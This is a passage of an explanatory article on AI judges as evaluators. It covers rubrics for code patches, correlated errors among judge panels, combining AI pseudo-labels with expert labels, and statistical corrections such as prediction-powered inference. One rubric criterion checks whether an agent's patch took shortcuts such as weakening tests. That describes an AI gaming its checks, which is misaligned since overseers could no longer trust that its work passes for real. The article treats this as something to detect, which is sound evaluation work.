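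Part of the problem may therefore be that the models read SMILES poorly. The chemists' question was also deliberately vague, and their answers reflect habits at one company that may not appear in a general-purpose model's training data. The test doesn't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show how current models would do, since the models tested date from 2024 or earlier and nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer ones.

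### Programmers' taste in code

Code is already text, so it is a useful test of whether conversion is the main obstacle. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs. Both programs in a pair solved the same problem but differed in one respect, such as the number of comments or how far the code was split into separate functions. Three experts from a pool of 73 rated each pair on a six-point scale, from strongly preferring one program to strongly preferring the other.

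The team first asked 13 AI models to state which style they preferred, and then to choose between two programs. GPT-5 mini chose the program that matched its stated preference only 25% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 27%. Random choices would have matched half the time, so these two models usually chose the program that went against their stated preference.

Swapping the order of the programs caused more trouble. GPT-5 mini chose the same program in both orders 63% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 35%, where choosing at random would again give 50%. One small open model, Qwen3-8B, never did, because it always chose the program in the same position. Newer models are now available, but the test takes little effort to run on any judge.

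Five of the models then rated the pairs on the experts' scale. Most of them used the extremes far more than the experts did. The exception was GPT-5 mini (which the paper calls GPT-5), whose ratings were spread over the scale much like the experts'. But its ratings of individual pairs differed from the experts' mean by an average of 1.85 points, more than those of all but one of the other models. A developer who compared only the overall spread would have missed this disagreement.

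The experts didn't agree much either. Two experts who rated the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 if they had chosen at random from the six ratings. The experts shared little taste for a model to match, so a model's distance from the average of three expert ratings is a weak test of its judgment.

Mokhova and colleagues also read 20 cases in which GPT-5 mini and at least one expert disagreed about efficiency. Sometimes the model assumed that typical inputs mattered, while the expert thought of the worst case. A clearer question might remove this difference of context. In other cases the model overlooked well-known facts about how fast an algorithm runs, or chose the slower program because it looked simpler.

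### Rubrics for code changes

A rubric can reduce misunderstandings between a person and an AI judge by stating the judge's criteria. If a rubric requires a program to stay fast on its worst input, the judge is less likely to apply a different standard, and a programmer who disagrees with the criterion can change it.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an AI agent write a separate rubric for each problem in SWE-bench Verified. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, explored the project's code first, so that its criteria could refer to specific files and functions. The criteria covered how much code the patch changed, whether it met the request, whether it took shortcuts such as weakening tests, and whether it should run properly. Each had a weight w from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). GPT-5 then gave a patch a mark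 m of 1 or 0 on each criterion, without running the code, and the score was

score = Σ(w × m) / Σw

To test the rubrics, the team generated 16 patches per problem, picked the highest-scoring one and checked whether it passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The table shows the share of problems solved with patches from two open models.

| How the patch was picked | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
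| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an AI agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| AI judge without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| AI judge with a rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Best possible choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The judge scored about four percentage points higher with the rubric than without one. Some of that gain may come from exploring the code, which the judge without a rubric did not do. But exploring wasn't enough by itself. When the agent instead used what it found to write its own patch, and the judge picked the candidate most similar to that patch, the results were worse than with no exploration (35.0% and 49.6%).

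Adding up weighted marks can rank a patch that fails an essential criterion above one that fails only less important criteria. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria with a total weight of 40. A patch that fails only one essential criterion scores 37/40, or 0.93. A patch that fails only two criteria of middle importance scores 36/40, or 0.90. The judge would pick the first patch, even if the criterion it failed was fixing the bug.

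### Whether the judge applies the rubric correctly

Experts can check a judge's marks one criterion at a time. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, did this for 24 investment-banking tasks in which AI agents had produced spreadsheets, slides and documents. Two bankers independently decided whether each of 2,464 criteria was met, and a senior reviewer settled the final answers. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.82. Novartis chemists who chose between molecules had reached a kappa of only 0.32 to 0.40. The tasks are very different, but narrow questions probably explain part of the gap.

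The team compared several AI judges' answers with the reviewer's. One judge, Gandalf, could open the original files and run programs on them. Archipelago read text extracted from the files, and AutoRubric read only the log of the agent's actions. The table gives the share of criteria each judge got wrong.

| What the criterion checks | Gandalf | Archipelago | AutoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A figure matches its source | 4.8% | 5.3% | 5.9% |
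| Required sections and files are present | 4.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| A calculation is right | 7.0% | 9.0% | 11.8% |
| Accounting conventions are followed | 10.9% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| A value is traceable across sheets or files | 15.4% | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| Fonts, colours and layout are right | 16.1% | 16.2% | 17.0% |
| All 2,464 criteria | 9.2% | 10.3% | 11.1% |

All three judges did much better than one that always answered "met", which would have been wrong on 33.7% of criteria. They had the most trouble with visual presentation, the category closest to taste, and opening the files barely helped there.

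Converting files to text mattered more in a second set of tasks, in which agents sent messages and made bookings. Archipelago's error rate rose to 21.8%, while Gandalf's was 5.3%. Text extracted from files may not show whether an agent sent a message. Similarly, a spreadsheet converted to plain text loses its formulas, so a judge can't check whether a total would update when an input changes.

### Whether the rubric captures what experts value

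Dücker and colleagues took the rubrics as given. A judge could apply every criterion perfectly and still choose badly, because the rubric might leave out something that matters. For example, an animated walk could pass a rubric covering jitter, sliding feet and the requested action, and still look stiff.

A team can tell whether the rubric is flawed or the judge is applying it badly by having experts mark a set of outputs on each criterion and also say which of those outputs they prefer overall. If the experts' marks don't predict their preferences, the rubric is at fault. If the experts' marks do predict them but the judge's marks don't, the judge is applying the rubric badly.

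A rubric written by experts may still fail, because experts may misdescribe their own criteria, as the Novartis chemists did. Structured interviews like those with the flight instructors may produce a better rubric.

Raghavendra and colleagues looked at cases in which a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. They used GPT-5 to classify the failed criteria, though it had also done the original marking. It classed 54% as useful, for instance because the patch had missed the root cause of a bug, and the rest as redundant, mistaken or too rigid about how to fix the problem. Their main experiment counts a patch as correct if it passes the tests, and METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of those. A stricter rubric might well be closer to the maintainers' standards, but only the maintainers could confirm that.

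### Consistent judges and repeated mistakes

Supporters argue that AI judges are more consistent than people. An AI judge doesn't tire or remember the previous pair, and it can apply the same instructions to every output. With the right settings, it also gives nearly the same verdict each time it is given the same prompt. Chemists, by comparison, repeated only about 80% of their own choices.

The order-swap results weaken this argument, since a judge that changes its verdict when two programs switch order is consistent only when the prompt is exactly the same. Even a judge that passed the test could be consistently wrong. If people are right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of three is right 84% of the time, and a majority of nine 95%. An AI judge that is right 80% of the time is more accurate than any one of these people, but asking it the same question nine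 times doesn't raise its accuracy if it always gives the same answer.

The difference between random and systematic errors also matters in training. If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, most labels still favour the better output, and a scorer can learn the right ranking from enough of them. If the wrong labels all come from pairs in which the better output is shorter, the scorer learns to score longer outputs higher, and more labels with the same bias reinforce the error.

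Some consistent errors do no harm. A judge that takes one point off every output still ranks them in the same order. Errors cause problems when they depend on something that differs between outputs.

Human mistakes aren't fully independent either. Code reviewers tend to miss faults in the last file, and a majority vote doesn't correct that. The strength of the objection to AI judges therefore depends on how many of their mistakes those judges share.

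Using several AI judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that would give the same information is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.21 provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 4.8. In up to 28% of the team's comparisons, one AI system seemed significantly better than another only because the calculation treated the judges' errors as independent.

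*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even smaller benefit, with nine judges worth between 2.0 and 2.4 independent ones. The panel's votes were also a poor guide to which questions people disagree about, so a developer who treats a unanimous vote as proof of a right answer may overlook that the question is a matter of taste.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their mistakes when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, even when those judges came from different companies.

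Rubrics don't remove shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a cheaper, faster type of judge. Both tended to give lower marks than human raters, and the language models repeated nearly all of the other type's high-confidence errors. Possible explanations are that the judges read the criteria too literally, missed unwritten conventions, or tended to avoid top marks, but the data can't distinguish between them.

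If the judges missed unwritten conventions, the cause is again tacit knowledge, and another judge using the same rubric would probably miss them too. Experts who know the conventions can find these errors by labelling a sample of the same outputs. Because an AI judge's errors follow a pattern, a fairly small sample may be enough to reveal it. Hossain and colleagues recommend using such trusted examples to choose how a panel should vote, because the best voting rule depends on whether most of the judges share an error or only a few.

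## Combining many cheap labels with few expert ones

An AI judge can label a hundred thousand pairs while a panel of experts labels a few hundred, but more AI labels won't remove the judge's systematic errors. A team with a small budget for experts therefore has to decide where they will help most. It can use their labels to finish training a scorer that started on pseudo-labels. Experts can take over the pairs that are hard for the judge, correct the rubric it applies, or label a sample that it has also labelled, so that the team can estimate the judge's error and subtract it.

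### Pseudo-labels first, human labels second

In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a music scorer on AI labels to learn roughly what people like, then adjusted it using human labels. The scorer gives each clip one score for musical quality and another for how well it fits the request, which may include a description, lyrics and a sample recording.

1. Qwen3-Omni, an open model that accepts audio, compared 129,545 pairs of generated clips on both questions. It saw each pair in both orders, and the team kept the roughly 110,000 pairs on which its verdicts did not change.
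2. The team trained the scorer on these pseudo-labels with the Bradley-Terry penalty, but treated each verdict as only 90% certain.
3. Thirty-one raters compared 4,027 pairs on the same two questions. The team set aside 500 of these pairs for testing.
4. The scorer then trained on the remaining human comparisons and on ratings of single clips from an older collection, 6,647 human labels in all. The team used the version from step 250, which it chose by accuracy on held-back data.

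The 90% in step 2 mattered. Like the soft labels Lee and colleagues took from PaLM 2, it keeps the scorer from becoming overconfident in verdicts that may be wrong. Here the penalty is smallest when the two scores differ by 2.2. The table shows how often differently trained scorers agreed with the raters on the 500 test pairs.

| Training | Musical quality | Fit to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 75.0% | 69.3% |
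| Pseudo-labels only | 71.0% | 71.8% |
| Pseudo-labels, then human labels | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Softened pseudo-labels, then human labels | 77.8% | 74.0% |

Adding 110,000 pseudo-labels to the human ones raised accuracy by three to five points when the labels were softened, but hardly at all when they weren't. The team also shortened the first stage when it softened the labels, but accuracy stayed near 75% on average even when that stage ran ten times as long, so the softening probably explains most of the gain.

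With 500 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about four points either way, so some of the gain could be luck. But starting from pseudo-labels also helped on other datasets. Accuracy on votes from Music Arena, a public site where people compare generated music, rose from 71.3% to 73.4%. In an older set of ratings, the average correlation with people's scores rose from 0.26 to 0.55.

The best scorer may have little room to improve. When raters judged the test pairs again, they matched the original labels about 75% of the time, which puts the ceiling on accuracy between 75% and 85%. The labels also reflect fairly quick impressions, since raters listened to a median of 13.5 seconds of each clip, and half of the clips lasted 30 seconds or more.

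Pseudo-labels alone brought average accuracy to 72%, about the same as 3,500 human comparisons did, so one human comparison was about as useful as 30 from the AI judge. That ratio doesn't hold indefinitely. Going from 64,000 pseudo-labels to 110,000 raised accuracy by only a point before the human stage and not at all after it.

A scorer can become more accurate than the model that labeled its training data. Qwen3-Omni agreed with the raters on only 60% of the test pairs for musical quality, but a scorer trained only on its labels reached 71%. Some of Qwen3-Omni's errors are probably random, and training on many pairs averages those out. The team had also discarded labels that changed with the order of the clips. Training on human labels then reduced the scorer's agreement with Qwen3-Omni on musical quality from 81% to 64%.

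The second stage may not remove all of the judge's biases. Qwen3-Omni picked the same clip on both questions for 91% of pairs, while people did so for 82%, so the judge was worse at separating a clip's quality from its fit. The finished scorer's two scores still had a correlation of 0.85. When Ma and colleagues replaced 40,000 of the pseudo-labels with labels from Google's Gemini, accuracy on the test pairs rose from 75.6% to 77.5%, but agreement with the older ratings fell, so adding a second judge did not remove the need for more human labels.

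### Giving people the hard pairs

Ma and colleagues did not use difficulty to choose which pairs people would label. A team can save expert time by letting the AI judge handle pairs in which one output is plainly better. Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *VA-Judger*, tested such a judge on short generated videos with sound. When the two clips came from generators of clearly different quality, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people's choices on 80% of 200 pairs. When both clips came from the same generator with different random noise, it matched them on only 60% of another 200, where guessing would match about 50%.

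People's own judgments may account for part of that drop, because two clips from the same generator are often nearly equal, which limits how well any judge can do. But labels of this quality are of little use for training whatever the cause, so the team split the work.

Gemini alone judged the 4,390 easy pairs. It scored each clip from 1 to 10 on five criteria (fit to the prompt, match between sound and picture, audio quality, video quality and coherence), gave a short reason for each score, and named a winner in each pair. The team trained Qwen3-Omni to imitate these written judgments.

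For each of the 9,146 hard pairs, people chose the better clip and ticked the criteria behind their choice, which is much quicker than writing a full judgment. Gemini then wrote the judgments, and the team kept one only if Gemini had picked the same winner and scored that clip higher on every criterion the person had ticked. The 4,436 judgments that passed, just under half, went into the next round of training.

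Gemini can name the right winner half the time by guessing, so an explanation that passes this filter may be a plausible story attached to a lucky guess. The ticked criteria remove some of these explanations. The filter also favours pairs that are easier for Gemini, and the last stage makes up for that by using nearly all the hard pairs in reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight judgments of each pair. Half of the reward was for naming the person's winner, and the other half depended on the share of ticked criteria on which the model scored that winner higher.

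| Pairs | Qwen3-Omni before training | VA-Judger |
|---|---|---|
| 400 easy pairs | 63% | 76% |
| 250 hard pairs, familiar generators | 55% | 66% |
| 500 pairs from five new generators | 55% | 63% |

Huang and colleagues then used VA-Judger as the reward for training a video generator called LTX-2. Twenty people made 4,000 choices among three versions of each video. They chose the version trained with VA-Judger 62% of the time, a version trained on a mix of computed measures and other scorers 28%, and the original 10%. This is good evidence for the trained judge as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the human labels on hard pairs contributed. Measuring that would require a second judge trained on Gemini's labels for the same pairs.

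### Predicting where a person helps

Huang and colleagues knew which pairs would be hard because they had built them that way. Most teams start with an unsorted mix of easy and hard pairs. MolSkill's program picked the pairs its scorer was most uncertain about, but chemists were its only raters. A team with both human and AI raters needs to know which pairs a human would label better than an AI. The AI's uncertainty may not show this, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer may be completely certain when it is wrong.

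Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, trained a program to answer that question for text:

1. They collected about 10,000 comparisons with both a human and an AI label.
2. From these, they fitted a model that predicts how well a scorer will perform if it trains on a given mixture of the two, such as human labels for medical questions and AI labels for everything else.
3. For a new collection, the program searches for the mixture with the highest predicted performance. People then label the comparisons assigned to them, and an AI judge labels the rest.

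Scorers trained on the chosen mixtures did 7–13% better on RewardBench, a standard test for scorers, than scorers trained on only one kind of label. The program also worked on collections it had not been fitted to. The advantage was 2–3% in a more practical test, where scorers picked the best of several answers.

The mixtures beat both all-human and all-AI labels. Human labels are therefore not always the better choice, even when a team can afford them, perhaps because human raters make mistakes on routine comparisons that an AI judge gets right. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. This may be because people and AI judges both do well on simple prompts and both struggle with the most complex ones.

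Somebody has to label thousands of comparisons before the program can save any work. "Better" here means better on a benchmark, and a mixture chosen to do well on RewardBench may not be the best one for judging melodies. For expert domains with a few hundred labels in total, a crude rule like the one in VA-Judger is more realistic.

### Having experts correct the rubric

When an expert corrects the rubric for a bug, an AI judge can apply the correction to every patch for that bug, whereas a label applies only to the patch the expert labeled. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, tried correcting rubrics at Google on bugs that automatic tools had found, such as code that reads an uninitialized value.

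They first measured how much people's verdicts depend on the rubric. Three engineers each wrote rubrics for five bugs and judged 52 patches, all of which passed the relevant test. Agreement between the engineers was low, with a kappa of 0.31. When an engineer judged the patches again with a colleague's rubric, the new verdicts agreed with that engineer's original ones at a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49. When two engineers used the same rubric, their kappa was 0.53 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the rubrics rather than the people applying them.

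The full method has three steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the bug report and the fix that was eventually accepted, and drafts a rubric with the cause of the bug, the requirements for a valid fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable ones.
2. An engineer edits the draft and notes the reason for each change. A second engineer checks the edits.
3. Gemini judges each new patch against the corrected rubric and returns "valid" or "invalid" with a reason.

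The engineers changed 44 of 50 drafts, and in the median draft the edits came to 14% of the text. They mostly deleted text. In 31 drafts they removed requirements that a good fix doesn't need to meet, such as extra tests, and in 10 they loosened requirements that only a copy of the known fix would have met. Nine drafts contained factual errors.

Editing a draft is probably easier than writing a rubric from scratch, much as the doctors in an earlier study could recognise their own decision weights better than chance. But a draft can also influence the person editing it. The engineers deleted material from 39 drafts and added material to only three. Shi and colleagues conclude that the drafts were too wordy rather than incomplete. The engineers may also have found it easier to notice a wrong requirement than a missing one.

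To test the judge, three engineers used the corrected rubrics to assess 115 patches for 48 bugs, and discussed their disagreements until they agreed on a verdict for each patch. They accepted 44 and rejected 71, although every patch had passed its test.

| What the AI judge received | Kappa with the engineers | Valid patches it accepted | Share of accepted patches that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
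| The known fix, no rubric | 0.39 | 84% | 56% |
| A rubric drafted without the template | 0.29 | 82% | 51% |
| A rubric drafted with the template | 0.38 | 66% | 60% |
| The corrected rubric | 0.57 | 93% | 65% |

Most of the improvement came from the experts' edits. An uncorrected draft of the rubric worked no better than showing the judge the known fix, and it led the judge to reject a third of the valid patches. On the 81 patches where the engineers had agreed from the start, kappa with the corrected rubric reached 0.75.

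The judge's rejections are more useful than its acceptances. It rejected 52 of the 115 patches, and only three of those were valid. A team could discard the rejected patches and have people check the 63 it accepted, 22 of which were bad. The engineers had disagreed about 14 of those 22.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The engineers who gave the final verdicts used the same rubrics as the judge and were on the team that developed the method. Their agreement with the judge shows that both applied the rubrics similarly, but not that the code's maintainers would accept the same patches. Each draft also relied on a known fix, which a team won't have for a new problem. Shi and colleagues have not yet measured how much time the method saves, which depends on how many patches each rubric is used for.

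Corrected rubrics suit code because engineers can usually say why a fix is wrong. An animator who can't explain what is wrong with a walk has no obvious way to edit a rubric about it. Such experts can still give verdicts, which a team can use to correct the judge's results.

### Correcting the judge's average

An AI judge that is usually right can still give a badly wrong estimate of how often people would prefer a new model's outputs to an old one's. For instance, suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions. Each model correctly answers every question the judge would get right, and some the judge would get wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the best model receives the lowest score.

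A small set of pairs labelled by both people and the judge can fix the average. The estimate is

corrected win rate = J_all + (H_shared − J_shared)

where J_all is the win rate the judge gives over a large set of pairs, and H_shared and J_shared are the win rates that people and the judge give on the shared pairs. If the shared pairs are a random sample of the same kind of pairs, J_all and J_shared are equal on average and cancel. What remains is the win rate people would give. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

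Say the judge gives the new model a win rate of 70% on 10,000 pairs. On another 200 pairs, which people have labelled too, the judge also gives 70%, while people give 60%. The two disagree on 25% of the shared pairs. The correction gives

0.70 + (0.60 − 0.70) = 0.60

so the estimate is 60%, exactly what the 200 human labels gave by themselves. The remaining hope is that the 10,000 AI labels have made it more precise.

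They haven't. The variance of an average is the variance of one item divided by the number of items. For a yes-or-no label with a win rate of 60%, the variance of one item is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the human labels alone give 0.24/200 = 0.00120. The corrected estimate has two sources of variance:

- The judge's average over 10,000 pairs contributes 0.7 × 0.3/10,000, or 0.00002.
- On the shared pairs, the human label minus the judge's is 1 for 7.5% of pairs, −1 for 17.5% and 0 for the rest. Its average is −0.10 and its variance is 0.25 − 0.10² = 0.24, so it contributes 0.24/200, or 0.00120.

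The total is 0.00122, slightly more than for the human labels alone. The judge's labels differ from people's so often that estimating its error is as hard as estimating the win rate directly.

### Giving the judge the right weight

The plain correction trusts the judge too much. A better version is

weighted win rate = H_shared + λ(J_all − J_shared)

The formula gives the plain correction when λ is 1 and leaves out the judge's verdicts when λ is 0. The term in brackets shows whether the shared pairs are unrepresentative. If the judge gives the model 74% on the shared pairs but 70% overall, the shared pairs probably favored the model more than usual, and the human figure should be lowered. The size of the reduction depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's.

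*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives the weight λ that minimises the estimate's variance. When AI labels are plentiful, λ is the covariance of the human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels. In the example, people and the judge both favour the new model on 52.5% of pairs, so the covariance is 0.525 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.105. The variance of the judge's labels is 0.21, so λ is 0.5. If the judge favoured the new model on 74% of the shared pairs and 70% overall, the estimate would drop from 60% to 58%.

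The gain in precision depends only on the correlation ρ between the two labels. With unlimited AI labels, each human label is worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. Here ρ² is 0.105² / (0.24 × 0.21), or 0.219, so each is worth 1.28 and the 200 are worth 256. (With 10,000 AI labels instead of an unlimited number, they are worth 255.) The margin of error shrinks from 6.8 percentage points to 6.0. The judge's own 70% has a margin of only 0.9 points, but it is about ten points too high.

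To reach a margin of three points, a team would need about 1,020 human labels without the judge and about 800 with it. That is a useful saving, but the team would still need most of the human labels.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method that builds the judge's two error rates into the estimate. In the example, the judge favours the new model on 87.5% of the pairs where people do and on 43.75% of the pairs where they don't. If such a judge favours the new model on 70% of all pairs, the true win rate must be 60%. The method can also let these error rates differ between kinds of output.

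### Why the gain rarely exceeds a factor of two

Dorner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, no correction can make a human label worth more than two. It doesn't matter how many AI labels the team adds. The conditions are:

- People and the judge each give a yes-or-no score, such as right or wrong, or won or lost.
- The outputs that people label are a random sample.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the scores, not the content of the outputs.
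- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model being judged succeeds.

The last condition describes a judge that is no better than the model. On yes-or-no questions, the judge's agreement equals its accuracy, so the condition holds whenever a new model is at least as accurate as its judge. Developers face this each time they test a model stronger than any existing judge.

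An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of tasks and the judge agrees with people on 90%. In the most helpful case, the judge is always right when it reports a success. It then reports a failure on 20% of tasks, and half of those are real failures. All the remaining uncertainty is in that 20%, where the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the leftover variance overall is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The variance of the human scores is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Each human label is therefore worth 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 labels used without the judge, and this approaches two as the success and agreement rates rise together toward 100%.

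Most judges are less helpful than that. Suppose people mark 90% of tasks as successes, and a program marks a random 90% as successes. The program would agree with people 82% of the time and get the average right, but its labels would be useless because they would have zero correlation with people's labels. The agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to how much expert time a judge will save.

In the earlier win-rate example, the judge's 75% agreement is higher than the model's 60% win rate, so the theorem doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to many preference tests, where two similar models each win about half the time. The correlation between the judge's labels and people's labels still limits the gain. If two music generators are evenly matched and the judge's errors fall equally on both, a judge that matches people 60% of the time, as Qwen3-Omni did on musical quality, makes each human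 label worth 1.04 labels without the judge. A judge that matches them 78% of the time, like the scorer Ma and colleagues trained, makes each label worth 1.46. To double the value of each label, the judge would have to match people 85% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible when raters agree with each other on 75% of pairs.

Experiments by Dorner and colleagues gave similar results. They used leading 2024 models to mark other models' answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and GPT-4 to compare chatbots' answers. The best possible gain stayed below two except when a leading model marked a very weak one, and on the exam it was often much lower. The gain was larger when the judge gave a probability instead of a yes or no. It then slightly exceeded two for a model about five points less accurate than the judge, but not for models closer to the judge's level. The theorem still applies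 to newer judges, because the models they assess have improved as well.

A team can do better if judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. This may happen when the judge can run a program that was hard to write, or when the team has enough human labels to train a specialised scorer. The team must then use different human labels for the correction than for training the scorer, or the scorer's errors will look smaller than they are. The limit also applies to cheap human labels. If paid workers stand in for chemists and are less accurate than the model, correcting their votes reduces the number of labels needed from chemists by at most half.

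### Random samples and hard cases

The correction needs human labels from a random sample of pairs, so it can be wrong if people label only the hard ones. Suppose half of the pairs are easy, and the judge overrates the new model by 2 points on the easy half and 18 points on the hard half, or 10 points overall. If the model's true win rate is 60%, the judge's estimate would be 70%. A correction based only on the hard pairs would subtract 18 points instead of 10 and give 52%.

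The team can avoid this by labelling a random sample from each group of pairs, correcting each group separately and weighting the results by each group's share of all pairs. It can still label more of the hard pairs. In tests by Dorner and colleagues, adding an AI judge to such a scheme rarely cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

### Training on corrected labels

A corrected average can rank models, but it doesn't tell a scorer which of two outputs is better. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to the training penalty. Their version of DPO works as follows:

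1. Compute the average DPO penalty over all the pairs with AI labels.
2. On the pairs with both labels, compute the penalty once with the AI label and once with the human label, and average the difference.
3. Subtract that difference from the average in step 1, and train the model to reduce the result.

When the AI and human labels match, the difference between their penalties is zero, so the correction affects training only when they disagree. Suppose the model in training gives A a 70% chance of beating B, the AI judge chose A, and a person chose B. The penalty is 0.36 with the AI label and 1.20 with the human label. Subtracting the difference (0.36 − 1.20 = −0.84) adds 0.84 to the penalty, which pushes the model towards B.

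If the human labels come from older outputs, step 2 also needs weights. A pair counts double if the current generator is twice as likely as the old one to produce it. These weights are hard to estimate when the two generators differ a lot.

When the labels for a pair disagree, the correction falls linearly and without limit as the model moves towards the person's choice. A model flexible enough to memorise individual pairs could therefore keep lowering the penalty on a few hundred expert labels without learning anything general. Xia and colleagues' guarantees for this method assume that rewards are bounded and that the set of possible models is not too complex. Under those assumptions, the method needs fewer human labels the more often the judge agrees with people.

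Another version doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. It directly estimates how often people would prefer the new model's outputs to the original's and corrects that estimate with the human labels. But the judge must assess fresh outputs throughout training, which takes more computation.

In the experiments, the team randomly flipped 40% of the labels in correctly labelled datasets to imitate an AI judge, then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. When the task was to write positive film reviews, ordinary DPO on this mixture produced a model that beat the starting model 84% of the time. The corrected method raised this to 93%, close to the 96% for a model trained on all the correct labels. It also did better than ordinary DPO on summaries.

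Random flips are an easy test because real judges make systematic errors, such as preferring long answers. For the film reviews, the "human" labels came from GPT-4o mini rather than people. The experiments compared the corrected method only with DPO on the mixture and DPO on all the correct labels. They didn't include a model trained on just the restored fifth, so we can't tell how much the AI labels added to the correct ones.

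## Testing whether a proxy reflects human judgment

Before training a model on a proxy, a team needs to know whether the proxy matches people's judgments. Validation tests this by comparing the proxy with human judgments that were not used to build it. The table is ordered roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
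| The scores correlate with another proxy's | The score is pure noise | Both proxies make the same mistakes |
| The scorer is accurate on held-out labels | It only memorised its training pairs | The accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often raters agree |
| Its accuracy is close to the ceiling | A much better scorer is possible for these labels | The scorer is far too confident |
| It is calibrated | Its stated chances are too high or too low | It learned habits of these raters or traces of these generators |
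| It is accurate with new raters and new generators | It works only on familiar people and outputs | It fails on outputs made to score well |
| People prefer a model's outputs after training on the proxy, without knowing which are which | The score rose but people saw no improvement | Something got worse that nobody asked the raters about |

Agreement between proxies is weak evidence that they reflect human judgment, because proxies often share mistakes. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), three language models classified programmers' reasons for making 5,303 changes to existing code, such as fixing a defect or adding a feature. Agreement among the models had a kappa of 0.84, but their agreement with a person who had labelled 618 of the changes was only 0.69 to 0.71.

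Held-out accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the ceiling set by disagreement between raters and the score of a trivial rule, such as always choosing the longer output. An accuracy of 76% is excellent if the ceiling is 78%, but unimpressive if the length rule gets 74%.

A scorer is calibrated if raters choose A about 70% of the time on pairs where it gives A a 70% chance. To check this, a team groups held-out pairs by predicted chance and compares each group's prediction with the votes. Suppose a scorer gives one option in each of 200 pairs about a 90% chance, and raters choose that option in 150 of them, or 75%. The scorer is then overconfident by about 15 points on those pairs.

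Accuracy doesn't measure whether a scorer's probabilities are well calibrated. If a team multiplied every score by ten, the scorer would pick the same winners, but a predicted 70% would become 99.98%. A model trained on those scores with a KL penalty would also drift further from its starting point, because multiplying the scores by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty's weight, β, by ten. Good calibration isn't enough by itself, though. If the outputs in each pair appear in random order, a scorer that always gives the first one a 50% chance of winning is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which output people prefer.

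Tests with new raters and new generators usually show a drop in accuracy, as they did for MotionCritic.

Blind comparison is the strongest evidence because it tests whether people prefer the outputs of a model trained with the proxy. For new requests, raters should see the old and new models' outputs in random order. They should also know what the user asked for, which the volunteers who judged the trained motion generator did not.

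### How many pairs a test needs

If a scorer has accuracy a on n test pairs, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

| Test pairs | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±18 points |
| 60 | ±10 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 500 | ±3.5 points |
| 2,000 | ±1.8 points |

A scorer that gets 16 of 20 pairs right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 62% to 98%. Halving that margin of error takes four times as many pairs.

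A team that wants to compare two scorers should test them on the same pairs. Suppose one scorer is right on 80% of pairs and the other on 75%. If each judged a different 500 pairs, the margin of error on the five-point difference is 5.2 points, so the difference could be luck. If both judged the same 500 pairs, and the better scorer alone was right on 7.5% of them and the other alone on 2.5%, the margin falls to 2.7 points.

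These formulas assume the pairs are independent. If 500 pairs come from only 50 requests, and a scorer tends to be right or wrong on all ten pairs for a request, the test is not much better than one with 50 pairs.

### The alternative annotator test

Even a precise accuracy figure doesn't tell a team whether an AI judge is good enough to replace a rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed comparing the judge with the raters it would replace. ("Annotator" is another word for rater.) The test has five steps:

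1. At least three raters label the same 50 to 100 items, and the AI judge labels them too.
2. The team sets one rater aside. For each item, it counts how many of the remaining raters agree with the judge and how many agree with the rater it set aside.
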